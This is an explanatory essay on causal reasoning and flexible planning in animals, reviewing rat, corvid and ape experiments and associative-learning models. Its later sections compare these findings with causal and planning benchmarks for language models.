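A map can show an animal where things are, but not what will happen if the animal acts on them. Predicting that takes causal knowledge, a term for several abilities. One is predicting an event from another that has occurred with it, as Pavlov's dog predicted food from the sound of a bell. It is harder to predict the result of an intervention, an action that sets a variable from outside. A barometer's reading can be used to predict the weather, for example, but turning the needle by hand doesn't bring rain. It is harder still to reason about a mechanism that is out of sight, such as a pipe under a table that connects two tubes of water.

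Associative learning explains the dog's behavior, and it can also explain how an animal learns the effects of actions it has already tried. It has more trouble explaining how an animal that has only watched events can correctly predict the result of its first intervention.

### Hearing a tone and making one

Suppose a light comes on in half of all trials. When it does, a tone and food each follow with probability 0.9, independently of each other. Neither occurs without the light. An animal that hears the tone but didn't see whether the light was on can infer that it was, because nothing else produces the tone. It should therefore expect food with probability 0.9.

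Now give the animal a lever that produces the tone. Pressing it has no effect on the light, which still comes on half the time, so the tone is no longer evidence about the light. The animal should expect food with probability 0.45:

- P(food | tone) = P(food | light) × P(light | tone) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- P(food | do(tone)) = P(food | light) × P(light) = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation do(tone) means that something outside the system produced the tone. In a diagram with one arrow from the light to the tone and another from the light to the food, this intervention removes only the arrow to the tone. If the tone itself caused the food, it would not matter what produced the tone. An animal that had learned only that tones go with food would expect food equally whether or not an intervention produced the tone.

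Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006), in *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, looked for this pattern in 32 rats. Over six days, each rat was given a light (or clicks, for some rats) followed by a tone 24 times, the same light or clicks followed by sugar solution 24 times, and a noise together with the sugar solution 24 times. Rats poke their noses into the feeder when they expect food, so the experimenters counted pokes during each ten-second sound.

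A lever then appeared in the chamber for the first time. For some rats, pressing it played the tone both in their own chamber and in the next one, where another rat heard it without having caused it. The rats that had caused the tone poked their noses into the feeder less often than those that had only heard it. The noise was the control, because it had been paired directly with sugar. As predicted, causing the noise did not lower the rats' expectation of sugar.

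In another experiment, some rats learned a chain of tone, then light, then sugar. Making the tone should then have been as good a sign of food as hearing it, and Blaisdell and colleagues found no difference between the two.

Unlike in the worked example, the rats never experienced the tone and the sugar on the same trial, so a rat that kept a strict count would have learned that the tone meant no sugar. Blaisdell and colleagues argue that after so few trials, rats combine the separate links and treat the missing event as one they failed to notice. The results were also less clear-cut than the summary suggests. With 23 rats left in the analysis, the contrast between tone and noise only just reached statistical significance. And among rats that made the tone, those that had learned the chain poked no more than those that had learned the light was a common cause, although the chain group had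 much more reason to expect sugar.

### Busy paws or causal inference?

*"Causal Reasoning" in Rats* (Dwyer, Starns and Honey, 2009) offered a simpler explanation called response competition. A rat that has just pressed the lever is at the lever, so it is less likely to have its nose in the feeder.

Blaisdell and colleagues had considered this possibility in their supporting material. Rats that made the noise had no trouble pressing the lever and then poking the feeder. Over the whole session, rats that made the tone pressed about as often as rats that only heard it (21 times against 19). But the total number of presses doesn't show what the rats were doing while the tone played.

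Dwyer and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment and recorded lever presses during the sounds. In *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour?*, Dwyer and Burgess (2011) report that the groups that pressed more during a sound poked the feeder less. The replication also failed to reproduce the crucial contrast, in which making the sound themselves changes how often rats poke the feeder when the sound and food share a common cause, but not when the sound directly causes the food. Dwyer and Burgess accept that rats might be capable of causal reasoning even if pressing and poking compete. They prefer the simpler account because of Morgan's canon, which is a weaker reason than the failed replication.

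Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, recorded the behaviour of 20 rats every tenth of a second, including before each tone. They confirmed that rats nose the feeder less during a tone they have caused. But in the ten seconds before touching the lever, these rats nosed the feeder more than the others did, which neither causal inference nor response competition predicts.

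Bowers and Timberlake think the rats were following a normal feeding sequence, in which a hungry rat searches the feeder, grabs or bites the lever as it would seize prey, and is then less inclined to search for a few seconds. Their best evidence is that rats whose lever did nothing also nosed the feeder more before touching the lever and less just afterwards, although these rats had produced no tone to reason about.

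They also point out that the rats could see that the light was off. By the calculation above, a rat that knows this should expect no food, no matter who makes the tone. The objection is weaker for the chain experiment, because Blaisdell and colleagues had removed the bulb and the rats could not check whether the light was on.

The feeding sequence doesn't explain why making the noise had no effect in the original experiment, and Bowers and Timberlake didn't include a noise of that kind. Leising and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the original experiment, later tried to show that rats treat their own actions differently from other events that come before a tone. In another 2018 paper, Bowers and Timberlake reply that rats may not treat a new event as a cause just because it comes first. Rats do look for food less after making the tone themselves, but it remains doubtful that this is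 because they have worked out that the light was probably off. Another laboratory tested for the contrast that would support this explanation and did not find it.

### The trap tube

The trap-tube task was meant to test knowledge of how objects work, which the rats didn't need. In its original form, the animal has to use a stick to push food out of a tube, away from a trap in the middle. Only a minority of capuchin monkeys and chimpanzees succeeded, even after dozens of trials.

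Experimenters then turned the tube upside down, so that the trap was above the food and harmless. The animals went on avoiding it, but this isn't strong evidence that they had learned a rule about where to push without understanding traps, because avoiding a harmless trap has no penalty and adult humans do it too. Passing this control isn't strong evidence of understanding either. As Seed, Hanus and Call (2011) explain in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children*, an animal that had learned to avoid something with a particular appearance might choose at random once it looked different.

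The original task also made demands unrelated to traps. In one study, apes could pull the food towards them as well as push it. Three succeeded, after an average of 44 trials, and all three stopped avoiding the harmless trap. In another, chimpanzees had to rake food across a table with a trap in it. They chose at random when two rakes were already in place, but 80% raked from the correct side on their first trial when they had only one rake to position. All eight chimpanzees in a third study learned to avoid a trap when they could move the food with their fingers.

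The rook transfer test described earlier used a tube with two traps. A black disc closed the bottom of the working trap, so food that fell in was lost. The other trap was harmless, either because a disc across the top let food slide over it or because it had no disc and food fell straight through. Seven of eight rooks learned to avoid the working trap in 30 to 140 trials.

The rooks could have done this just by avoiding a disc at the bottom. The transfer tests therefore used only the two harmless traps and changed the surroundings. In one test, stoppers blocked the ends of the tube, so the bird had to pull the food away from the disc and let it fall through. In the other, the tube lay flat on a shelf, so the food could not fall out and the bird had to pull it towards the disc. One rook out of seven solved both.

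The one bird in seven that passed both tests probably didn't do so by luck. Each test had 20 trials. A bird choosing at random would get at least 15 right about 2% of the time, and would do so on both tests only about once in 2,300 attempts. One of eight chimpanzees also solved both tests in a similar apparatus. Chimpanzees with experience of that apparatus then quickly solved a new one of a different size, shape, colour and material, while all but one of the inexperienced chimpanzees failed to solve it within 150 trials. Three of six New Caledonian crows learned the two-trap tube, and those three then solved the quite different trap table.

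In a 2011 lecture, Penn summed up several of the same experiments by saying "success doesn't transfer". That is true of most of the rooks and chimpanzees, but a few did pass. The results show that these animals can understand traps beyond one familiar cue, but few do, at least after the training they received.

### Stones in water

In Aesop's fable, a thirsty crow drops stones into a pitcher until the water is high enough to drink. Experimenters have turned the story into a test in which food floats in a tube, just out of reach. Wild birds aren't known to raise water levels this way, so the task should be equally new to all birds. But before the test, the birds have to learn to drop stones, usually onto a platform that collapses and releases food.

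In *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement* (2014), Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues gave wild-caught New Caledonian crows six versions of the task, with 20 trials of each. Later that year, in *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances*, Logan, Jelbert and colleagues repeated them with other crows and changed several details. The table shows the percentage of objects the crows dropped correctly and, for the repeat, how many crows passed.

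| Correct choice | Jelbert and colleagues | Logan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Water, not sand | 76 | 74 (3 of 5 crows) |
| Sinking objects, not floating ones | 88 | 85 (6 of 6) |
| Solid objects, not hollow ones | 89 | 95 (6 of 6) |
| Narrow tube, not wide, at the same water level | 39 | 64 (4 of 6) |
| Wide tube with high water, not narrow with low | 87 | 79 (3 of 4) |
| Tube with a hidden connection to the food | 49 | 47 (1 of 5) |
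| Tube with a visible connection to the food | Not tested | 44 (0 of 5) |

An object raises the water much more in a narrow tube than in a wide one. The crows in the original study didn't seem to know this, but they had 12 objects, enough to get the food from either tube. Logan and colleagues provided only four, so the crows could succeed only with the narrow tube, and most then learned to choose it. Three of these crows later switched to the wide tube when the water in the narrow one was too low, so they weren't simply preferring narrow tubes. But their first choices in these tests were no better than chance, so they may have learned by watching how far the food rose after each drop, without already understanding how width matters.

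The U-tube version of the task hides the connection between tubes. The food floats in a tube too thin for stones, and a pipe under the table connects this tube to one of two wider ones, which is identified by coloured marks. A subject could succeed by inferring that the pipe exists, by noticing which tube makes the food rise, or by learning which colour marks the correct tube. In earlier research, most eight-year-old children succeeded, mainly by learning which tube worked. Eurasian jays failed, as did all four crows that Jelbert and colleagues tested.

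Jelbert and colleagues suggest that the birds failed because they understood something about water. A stone dropped in one tube raised the water in another, which goes against how water should behave and may have stopped the birds from learning a simple rule. The two wide tubes were also close together, which may have made them harder to tell apart.

When Logan and colleagues moved the tubes farther apart, one crow, Kitty, succeeded. They then removed the coloured marks and uncovered the pipe. Kitty now chose at random, like the other four crows, so she had probably learned which colour to choose. But the crows rarely bent down to look at the pipe, so their failure is weak evidence that they could not have understood it.

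The crows' best scores were the least informative. Logan and colleagues gave crows solid and hollow objects of equal weight to drop on a platform. Either kind would work, but 95% of the objects they dropped were solid. The crows may simply have preferred objects that resembled the stones from their training.

Miller, Jelbert and colleagues (2016), in *Performance in Object-Choice Aesop's Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases*, tested this explanation. Before seeing the water task, their five crows picked sinking objects first in 29 of 30 trials, and solid objects equally often. The experimenters then rewarded the crows for choosing the opposite. In the first five trials with water, only 31% of the objects the crows dropped were sinking ones, compared with 71% in the two earlier studies. Over 30 trials this rose to 61%, so the crows did learn. Children aged five to nine chose sinking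 objects 80% of the time in the first five trials, and similar training did not significantly affect their choices.

Miller and colleagues then trained four of the crows with sinking objects and a leaking tube, so that dropping the objects in didn't help, and with floating balls and a tube that an experimenter visibly topped up with a syringe after each drop. In the first five trials with an ordinary tube, the crows dropped 120 balls and only 19 sinking objects. The experimenters interpret this as the crows choosing the objects that had earned a reward over the ones that would work. But the water had risen after each ball during training, so a crow that had learned from its own interventions which objects raise water would have made the same choice.

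### Can animals reason about causes they can't see?

In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that human and animal minds differ in kind, not just in degree as Charles Darwin thought. In their view, animals learn relations they can perceive, such as food being on one side of a trap, but only people reinterpret these as examples of a general relation in which different things can play the same role. Penn applied this idea to causes in a lecture, saying that a chimpanzee may learn to push food away from a trap or to make a tool touch the food, but only a person thinks of gravity or rigidity as affecting many tasks that look nothing alike.

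In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, Wasserman (2008) replied that Penn and colleagues may have been too quick to dismiss animals' abilities, and noted that researchers don't yet know how relational thought develops in people. Seed and colleagues replied in more detail, comparing tasks in which a cue was causally connected to the food with tasks in which a similar cue predicted the food just as reliably but had no physical connection to it. If animals rely only on appearances, they should learn both kinds of task equally well.

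In one experiment, 12 chimpanzees and bonobos could pull either of two strings with food at the far end, one unbroken and one with a gap in the middle. Eight learned to pull the unbroken string. In another version, a lid covered the middle of both strings, and a broken and an unbroken piece of string were stuck on top, each above the string it matched. None of the apes succeeded in 100 trials, and most young children failed that version too.

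In another experiment, two closed cups sat on the ends of a balanced beam. The experimenter hid food in one cup and let go of the beam, and that end sank. Chimpanzees chose the lower cup. They had no such preference when the experimenter pushed one end down by hand, although the cups moved in the same way.

In a third study, chimpanzees quickly learned to open the heaviest of five bottles to find juice, but not to open the one with a different colour. When experimenters made both weight and colour arbitrary signs of food, chimpanzees learned to use weight no faster than colour. They seem to use weight readily when there is a physical reason for it to matter, rather than because they notice it more easily than other cues.

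From these results, Seed and colleagues conclude that animals can have *structural* knowledge, such as knowing that a barrier is solid. This knowledge goes beyond the appearance of one object, but unlike symbolic knowledge, it doesn't let one thing stand for another. On this view, other animals can also go beyond appearances, though humans may still be unique in using symbols.

The experiments with arbitrary cues are good evidence against the simplest associative explanation, but weaker evidence that chimpanzees think about unobservable causes. A chimpanzee can feel weight in its hand and has seen many heavy things sink, so it could have learned how heavy things move without knowing why. People disagree about whether to call such knowledge causal, and another success on a balance beam won't settle the disagreement. A better test would present the same mechanism in a form unlike anything the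 animal had met. The few rooks, crows and chimpanzees that solved new trap problems come closest to passing such a test.

### Recalling causes and discovering them

A language model's training text is full of causal knowledge from people who did the experiments. For example, many people have written that turning a barometer's needle won't bring rain, so a model can get this right. Such knowledge is useful, but it doesn't cover a machine that nobody has described. To learn how that machine works, the model has to choose interventions, observe their effects and revise its hypotheses.

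Early criticism focused on recall. In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Zečević and colleagues argued that text states so many causal facts that a model can give correct causal answers by learning which statements go together. The obvious test uses causes the model can't have read about.

Jin and colleagues built two such tests in 2023. CLadder has about 10,000 questions generated from causal diagrams, including calculations like the one about the tone and the food. Some questions use invented words or contradict common sense. GPT-4 got about 70% right with a prompt that led it through the steps, compared with about 50% for guessing. In Corr2Cause, the model is told which variables are correlated and must decide whether a particular causal claim follows. Seventeen models scored close to chance. Further training raised the scores greatly, but they fell again when the experimenters renamed the variables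 or reworded the questions.

These results predate models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length in writing, so they provide little evidence about current models. In both tests, the model also received all the information and had to draw a conclusion, without being able to intervene.

A system trained on text has only read about other people's interventions, but it could still learn from them how to find causes, as well as what the causes are. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (2023), Lampinen and colleagues trained agents only to imitate an expert's recorded experiments. The agents could then experiment on variables in combinations absent from the records and use what they found.

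### Blickets and games without instructions

Psychologists use a device called a blicket detector to study how children discover causes. It lights up when someone puts certain objects, called blickets, on it, and the child has to find out which objects are blickets. A language model was probably trained on descriptions of the device, but those descriptions aren't enough to identify the blickets in a new game.

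The difficulty depends on the hidden rule. Suppose objects A and B are blickets and C is not. If one blicket is enough, testing each object separately identifies the blickets in three tries. If the machine needs both blickets together, all three tests fail, and the objects have to be tested in combination. Someone who assumes one blicket is enough will instead conclude that there are none.

GX-Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, gave language models a text version of the blicket test, in which they chose which objects to try on a machine to find out which ones, called blickets, turn it on. Models of different sizes and from different developers usually succeeded when one blicket was enough to turn on the machine, but had much more trouble when it needed several at once. Adults have a similar bias, while young children are more open to the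 rule that requires several. The models did better when a procedure made them list possible rules and eliminate those that the evidence contradicted.

That improvement bears on the distinction between competence and performance, because the models could use evidence to choose between rules once they had considered the right ones. They failed mainly because they relied on an assumption that is usually correct, much as adults avoid a trap even when it is harmless. The study tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the bias may have changed.

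ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of short games on a grid of coloured squares. The games come without instructions, so a player has to discover what the controls do, which objects matter and what counts as winning. People could solve all the games, while the leading models of the time scored below 1%. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so a model that finishes a level after a lot of trial and error still scores poorly.

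At the launch, then, the models lacked an ability that people had, at least at anything like human efficiency. But that result is almost nine months old, and developers have since replaced all the models that produced it. The rapid rise in FrontierMath scores shows how quickly such results can become outdated. The launch scores are therefore evidence only of a gap in March 2026.

### Choosing research experiments

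The strongest evidence against a general gap comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended research tasks. The model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Compared with the best expert attempt on each task, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, needing about 43% as much experimental computing to make the same progress. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

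In an experiment of this kind, the researcher intervenes on a system by changing part of it, sees what happens and decides what to change next. The same coding agent ran the experiments, so programming skill can't easily explain the model's advantage. The advantage is strong evidence that language models can choose useful interventions and learn from the results, as well as repeat causal facts.

Some of the same skill should help with an unfamiliar physical device. Whether studying a training run or a box with levers, a good experimenter looks for a test that will eliminate as many explanations as possible. With eight equally likely explanations, tests that each eliminate half of those remaining find the right one in three steps, while tests that check one explanation at a time may take seven.

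Knowing which explanations to consider is less likely to carry over. An AI researcher starts with a large literature on what usually affects a model's results, such as the amount of data or network size, and each experiment returns numbers. Someone with a strange box first has to decide what the variables are. The colour of a lever could matter, or its weight, or how long someone holds it down. A model that knows one field well might choose excellent experiments there and still test the wrong things on the box, as the models in the blicket game did when they assumed that one object was enough.

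The box also adds difficulties unrelated to causation. A model that misreads a lever's position, or loses track of what it has already tried, will draw the wrong conclusion from a well-chosen experiment.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by building the same hidden causal structure into a research problem, a written description of a box with unlabelled controls, and a real box that the model sees through a camera. If the model did well only on the research problem, its skill would depend on knowledge of the field. If it also did well on the written box but failed on the real one, the likely obstacle would be seeing, handling or keeping track of the device. All eight TasteVal tasks were in AI research, the field where a model's training text probably helps it most.

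## Flexible planning

Someone who knows what an action will cause can do something now that will only be useful later. Flexible planning means choosing an action now for a specific later situation, and changing that choice when the situation changes. A walker who packs a raincoat because rain is forecast for tomorrow, and unpacks it when the forecast improves, is planning flexibly.

Animals can prepare for the future without planning. Some preparation is instinctive. Birds that migrate before winter are probably reacting to signals in the present. Scrub-jays, which hide food to eat later, will hide stones if they have no food. Habit can also look like preparation. William James described going upstairs to change for dinner and ending up in bed in a nightgown. An animal may also come to value an object for itself because the object has often led to food. A rabbit that has repeatedly heard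 a click before getting food will work for the click alone. An animal that values a tool in this way might carry it off without expecting to use it.

### The spoon test and the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis

The psychologist Endel Tulving based the best-known test of planning on an Estonian story. A girl dreams of a birthday party where the guests are eating chocolate pudding, but she can't have any because she didn't bring a spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed. *Children's mental time travel into the future* describes a task for children based on the story. A child comes across a problem, such as a locked box with no key. Later, in a different place, the child picks one of several objects to take back. Children usually pass from about the age of four.

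The method is older than the story's use in psychology. Osvath and Persson (2013), in *Great apes can defer exchange*, trace it to Wolfgang Köhler, who studied chimpanzees in the early twentieth century. He suggested keeping a reward in one room and the means of getting it in another, and letting the animal into the two rooms at different times.

According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, animals cannot act for a need they do not currently feel. A full animal that stores food for tomorrow's hunger would be evidence against it, unless the storing is instinctive. Thom and Clayton (2015), in *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking*, call refuting this hypothesis the field's gold standard. An animal can pass the spoon test, by keeping a tool for later use, without refuting the hypothesis. For example, an ape that always wants grapes may keep a tool for getting them because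 it wants some now.

### Apes that kept a tool overnight

In *Apes save tools for future use*, Mulcahy and Call (2006) gave bonobos and orangutans a spoon test. The apes first learned to get grapes out of a device by pushing a plastic pipe into a slot. In the test, a clear panel blocked the device, and the ape could pick up the pipe, a dowel, a dish or a bowl. The experimenters then led the ape to a waiting room and removed any objects it had left behind. An hour later, they removed the panel and let the ape back in. It could get the grapes only if it had taken the pipe to the waiting room and brought it back.

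Six apes had 16 trials each. They succeeded seven times on average, with a range from two to 15, according to Science News' *Mental Leap*. Two of the best apes then did the test with a 14-hour overnight delay. Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead* reports that a bonobo called Kuno succeeded in eight of 12 overnight trials.

The apes may have liked the pipe only because it had led to grapes. As a control, Mulcahy and Call rewarded other apes for bringing back the right tool when there was no device to use it on. These apes rarely brought it back, which seems to count against a simple association between tool and food. But they had less opportunity to learn one, because the reward came long after they picked up the tool and had no obvious connection with it.

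The psychologist Daniel Povinelli also objected that the apes had used only the pipe before, so the other objects "might as well be books of Shakespeare". Most of the apes also didn't bring the pipe back consistently until about halfway through the trials, as one would expect if they were learning from the rewards.

However, a long history of reward isn't always enough to make an ape take an object for later use. Dufour and Sterck trained chimpanzees to swap a particular object for food. The chimpanzees learned this well, but failed to collect the object when the swap would take place an hour later. Osvath and Persson repeated the experiment with two chimpanzees and two orangutans that were used to swapping things with people, and found that both species could do it. The failure in the first experiment is a problem for the simplest associative explanation, but it doesn't show that the apes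 in the second were planning.

### Jays and tomorrow's breakfast

In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues tested whether western scrub-jays store food where they will need it. Yong (2008), in *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future*, describes how eight jays spent alternate mornings in two rooms. They always got breakfast in one room and never in the other. The evening before each morning, they ate powdered pine nuts, which they couldn't store. After three mornings in each room, they unexpectedly got whole pine nuts in the evening, which they could store in trays of sand in both rooms. They stored about three times as many nuts in the room without breakfast.

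The jays might have stored food there simply because they associated that room with hunger. A second experiment tested this by providing breakfast in both rooms, with peanuts in one and dog food in the other. The jays tended to store each food in the room that normally lacked it.

The jays couldn't have learned this from the results of earlier storing, because each experiment gave them only one chance to store food. But Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) discuss another explanation, compensatory caching, in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*. Jays may tend to store food wherever it has been scarce. Spreading food around would protect a wild jay against thieves, and the jay would only need to remember where food was scarce.

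Amodio and colleagues designed a test in which planning and compensation would lead to opposite choices. Eurasian jays visited three rooms in turn over nine days, and the food alternated daily. If room A had peanuts on days 1 and 7 and macadamia nuts on day 4, the bird would be due back there on day 10, with macadamia nuts for breakfast. A bird planning for day 10 should store peanuts in room A. A compensating bird should store macadamia nuts there, because it has found them there less often. The jays did neither and spread their food evenly over the rooms.

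This result doesn't refute the scrub-jay study. The experiments used a different species, with nine birds in the first and eight in the second. The birds also had to combine a three-day cycle of rooms with a two-day cycle of foods to plan correctly, which is much harder than remembering which room has no breakfast. But the result doesn't support either explanation of the earlier findings.

Other experiments tested the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis more directly by giving jays as much of one food as they wanted just before they could store it. The jays still stored that food if they would lack it later, although they had little appetite for it at the time. But the birds stored and recovered food several times, so finding a useful store could have reinforced the earlier behavior that created it.

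Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, tested how much this kind of learning could explain. (Nicola Clayton had worked on the original scrub-jay study.) They distinguish three ways of using experience. In model-free learning, experience directly changes how likely an animal is to choose each action. In model-based learning, the animal learns what leads to what and can use that knowledge to plan when it has to choose. In buffer-based learning, it stores its past experiences in sequence and can replay them, for example to repeat an action that worked.

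Brea and colleagues' main simulation was model-free. A simulated bird that was hungry near a storage site became slightly more likely to store food there. Success or failure in recovering food also changed where it stored food next time. With ten times as many birds as in the real experiments, the simulation reproduced 85–90% of the most significant results from 28 experiments on memory, appetite and planning. A version with an explicit planning component did no better. The researchers had to adjust the settings separately for each experiment, because no single set fitted them all. The simulations therefore show that the jays' behaviour doesn't require planning, but not which mechanism real jays use.

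### Ravens with stones and bottle caps

Jays store food in the wild, so an instinct for storing may explain much of what they do in these tests. *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) avoided this problem by using two tasks that wild ravens don't do: dropping a stone into an apparatus to release food, and trading a bottle cap to a person for food.

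Four ravens from a group of five took part in each task. Before the test, they used the stone several times and exchanged the bottle cap 35 times. They also handled other objects and learned that these never produced food. In the test, a raven chose from a tray that held the useful object and three useless ones. The apparatus or the person appeared only later. In two of the four experiments, the tray also held a small piece of food that the raven could eat at once, but choosing it meant giving up a better reward later.

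The table shows how often the ravens took the useful object.

| Delay before use | Food on the tray | Stone | Bottle cap | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 89% | 99% | 25% |
| 17 hours | No | 94% | 100% | 25% |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 74% | 73% | 20% |
| None | Yes | 100% | 100% | 20% |

Kabadayi and Osvath thought two results showed that the ravens weren't just choosing an object they had learned to value. All the ravens chose the useful object on their first trial of each task, before they could have learned from the delayed reward. They also chose it more often when they could use it immediately, which suggests that they took the delay into account.

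But the stone was the right choice in every trial of one task, and the bottle cap was the right choice in every trial of the other. A raven could therefore have succeeded by always taking whichever object had led to food. The experiment never tested whether a raven would choose a different object if it was going to need a different one.

### How value can spread back to a tool

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, worked out in detail how a bird might learn to do this. In Lind's model, an animal stores two kinds of value. The action value *v*(S→B) is its estimate of how good it is to perform behaviour B when it perceives S. The stimulus value *w*(S) is how rewarding it has become just to perceive S. Suppose the animal perceives S, does B and then perceives S′. Both values change:

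- Δ*v*(S→B) = *α* × [*u*(S′) + *w*(S′) − *v*(S→B)]
- Δ*w*(S) = *α* × [*u*(S′) + *w*(S′) − *w*(S)]

Here *u*(S′) is the inborn value of what comes next, which is high for food and zero for a stone or an apparatus. The learning rate *α* sets how far each experience moves a value towards the value of what followed. Lind used 0.2, so each experience moves it a fifth of the way.

To see how value reaches the stone, suppose a bird takes the stone, sees the apparatus, puts the stone in and gets food worth 6. All actions start with a value of 1, as in Lind's simulations. This example starts the stimulus values at 0 and leaves out the small penalty that Lind gave to each action.

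On the first trial, taking the stone leads only to the sight of the apparatus, which has no value yet. The value of taking the stone therefore changes by 0.2 × (0 + 0 − 1) = −0.2, from 1 to 0.8. Putting the stone in the apparatus then produces food, so the apparatus gains a stimulus value of 0.2 × (6 + 0 − 0) = 1.2.

On the second trial, taking the stone leads to something worth 1.2. The value of taking the stone rises by 0.2 × (0 + 1.2 − 0.8) = 0.08, to 0.88. Food then raises the value of the apparatus again, which makes taking the stone still more valuable on the next trial.

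| Trials completed | Value of seeing the apparatus | Value of taking the stone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 2.93 | 1.14 |
| 8 | 4.99 | 3.15 |

Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. The bird learns to take the stone even though taking it never directly produces food. If the bird learned by the first rule alone, without stimulus values, the value of taking the stone would fall towards zero.

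A further rule sets the probability of choosing an action, based on its value *v*, as exp(*βv*) for that action divided by the sum of exp(*βv*) for all the available actions. A larger *β* makes the animal choose the most valuable action more consistently, and Lind set it to 1. Lind gives the ravens' minimum training with the stone as eight trials and assumes that they tried the useless objects five times. Those five failures would lower the value of taking a useless object from 1 to 0.33. A bird choosing between the stone and three useless objects would then take the stone about 85% of the time, compared with about 74% without the failures.

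The same calculation gives almost 99% for the bottle cap after 35 exchanges. A bird that learned in this way would have about an even chance of choosing correctly on all eight first trials. The first trials are therefore no evidence against the possibility that the ravens relied on values they had learned in training.

### What the simulations reproduced

Lind simulated 500 animals for each study, using the same learning settings for apes and ravens. The simulated animals chose the useful object much more often than expected by chance. The ravens did better than the apes, as in the real studies, because they had more training and had learned that the other objects were useless.

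The simulated ravens also turned down the small piece of food because the stone or bottle cap had become more valuable to them, even though the choice looks like self-control. When there was no delay, they chose almost perfectly, because every choice of the useful object could lead straight to a reward. With a delay, only every second such choice could. So the difference that Kabadayi and Osvath attributed to the ravens' sense of time may also come from how often the birds received rewards.

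The simulations underestimated how often the ravens chose the stone. Lind thinks this may be because those birds had long experience of people and experiments. The fit was worst for the apes that received a reward without using the tool. These apes brought the tool back less often than the simulated ones. The model also doesn't include hunger or other changing needs, so it doesn't cover the experiments on storing food.

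In a reply to critics, Kabadayi and Osvath defined flexible planning as "making decisions about futures outside one's current sensory scope" in tasks the animal isn't predisposed to do. Lind points out that the simulated animals meet this definition, although they can't imagine any future. The definition used here is stricter because it requires the choice to change with the later situation.

### Crows that needed different tools

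*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) tested for this change. The team, which included researchers who had disagreed about earlier animal studies, registered its study plan in advance. The crows learned to get meat out of a tube with a stick, collapse a platform with a stone, and operate a food dispenser with a hook.

Next, they learned the order of events. A crow saw food in the tube for a minute, then moved to another compartment. Five minutes later, it could choose one item from a tray holding the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball and a piece of food. Ten minutes after that, it could go back to the tube. The best choice was the stick if the tube held meat, but if the tube held only apple and there was meat on the tray, it was best to take the meat at once.

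In the test, the crow saw either the platform or the dispenser instead of the tube. It had used both devices before, but never with these delays. Four of the nine crows that started training reached the test. They chose correctly in 9, 7, 7 and 3 of 10 trials. A bird choosing at random among the five options would average 2 correct choices in 10 trials, and would get 7 or more less than once in 1,000 sets of 10.

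Lind's model as it stands can't explain this. It gives each tool a value based on past rewards, and choosing the stick had brought the most reward in the preceding training. A crow that chose by these values alone would have kept taking the stick, even though it was always the wrong choice in the test.

Chance may be a poor comparison, though. The crows had largely ignored the ball and the apple, so Boeckle and colleagues repeated the analysis as if there were only three options, and the same three crows still passed. A crow might also have learned that the stick was useful only for the tube. If it then guessed between the stone and the hook, it would get at least 7 out of 10 right about 17% of the time and at least 9 right about 1% of the time, so only the best crow's score is convincing on its own.

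Boeckle and colleagues could not completely rule out associative learning. During training, the platform and the stone had been paired with each other and with food. A crow that remembered the platform five minutes after seeing it might therefore take the stone because of that association, without expecting to return. The researchers suggest visibly removing or destroying the device before the crow chooses. A crow that takes the stone because it expects to use it should then take the apple instead, while one that relies on the association should still take the stone.

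Mulcahy (2018), in *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use*, used a similar control with an orangutan called Riau. Riau used a long, heavy stick to rake in fruit, two pieces at a time. During the one-minute waits, he wedged the stick into a fence so he didn't have to hold it. He did this in 59 of 60 waits when there was more fruit to come, but only once in 12 after seeing that the container was empty. He never hung up a smaller, lighter stick, which was easy to hold.

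Riau's behaviour changed depending on whether he would need the tool again, as flexible planning requires. But the wait was short, and the sight of an empty container may have made him stop without any thought about the future. The evidence also comes from only one animal. A much stronger test would combine this control with the crows' choice of tools and longer delays.

Failures also need careful interpretation, as tests on people show. The crow experiment was partly a response to a 2018 study by Dickerson and colleagues, in which children under five remembered which problem they had seen but chose at random between two tools that had both earned rewards. Miller, Frohnwieser and colleagues (2020), in *A novel test of flexible planning in relation to executive function*, then gave 87 children a version of the crow test, and four- and five-year-olds did better than three-year-olds. Martin-Ordas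 (2020), in *What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal Planning*, found that even adults struggled to pick out two necessary tools before they started using either. Adults can certainly plan, so an animal's failure on such a task may not mean that the animal can't plan.

### Stacking blocks under other names

The problem Lind raised for ravens also applies to language models trained with reinforcement learning, because this training can strengthen the early steps of a successful task whether or not the model represents what those steps are for.

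Early tests of planning in language models used block-stacking problems. Suppose block C is on block A, and B is on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A planner has to move C to the table, put B on C and then put A on B. If it puts A on B before B is on C, it meets part of the goal but then has to undo that step. PlanBench, which Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2022, contains hundreds of such problems. Its disguised versions test transfer by replacing "pick up", "stack" and the other terms with unrelated words while keeping the rules the same.

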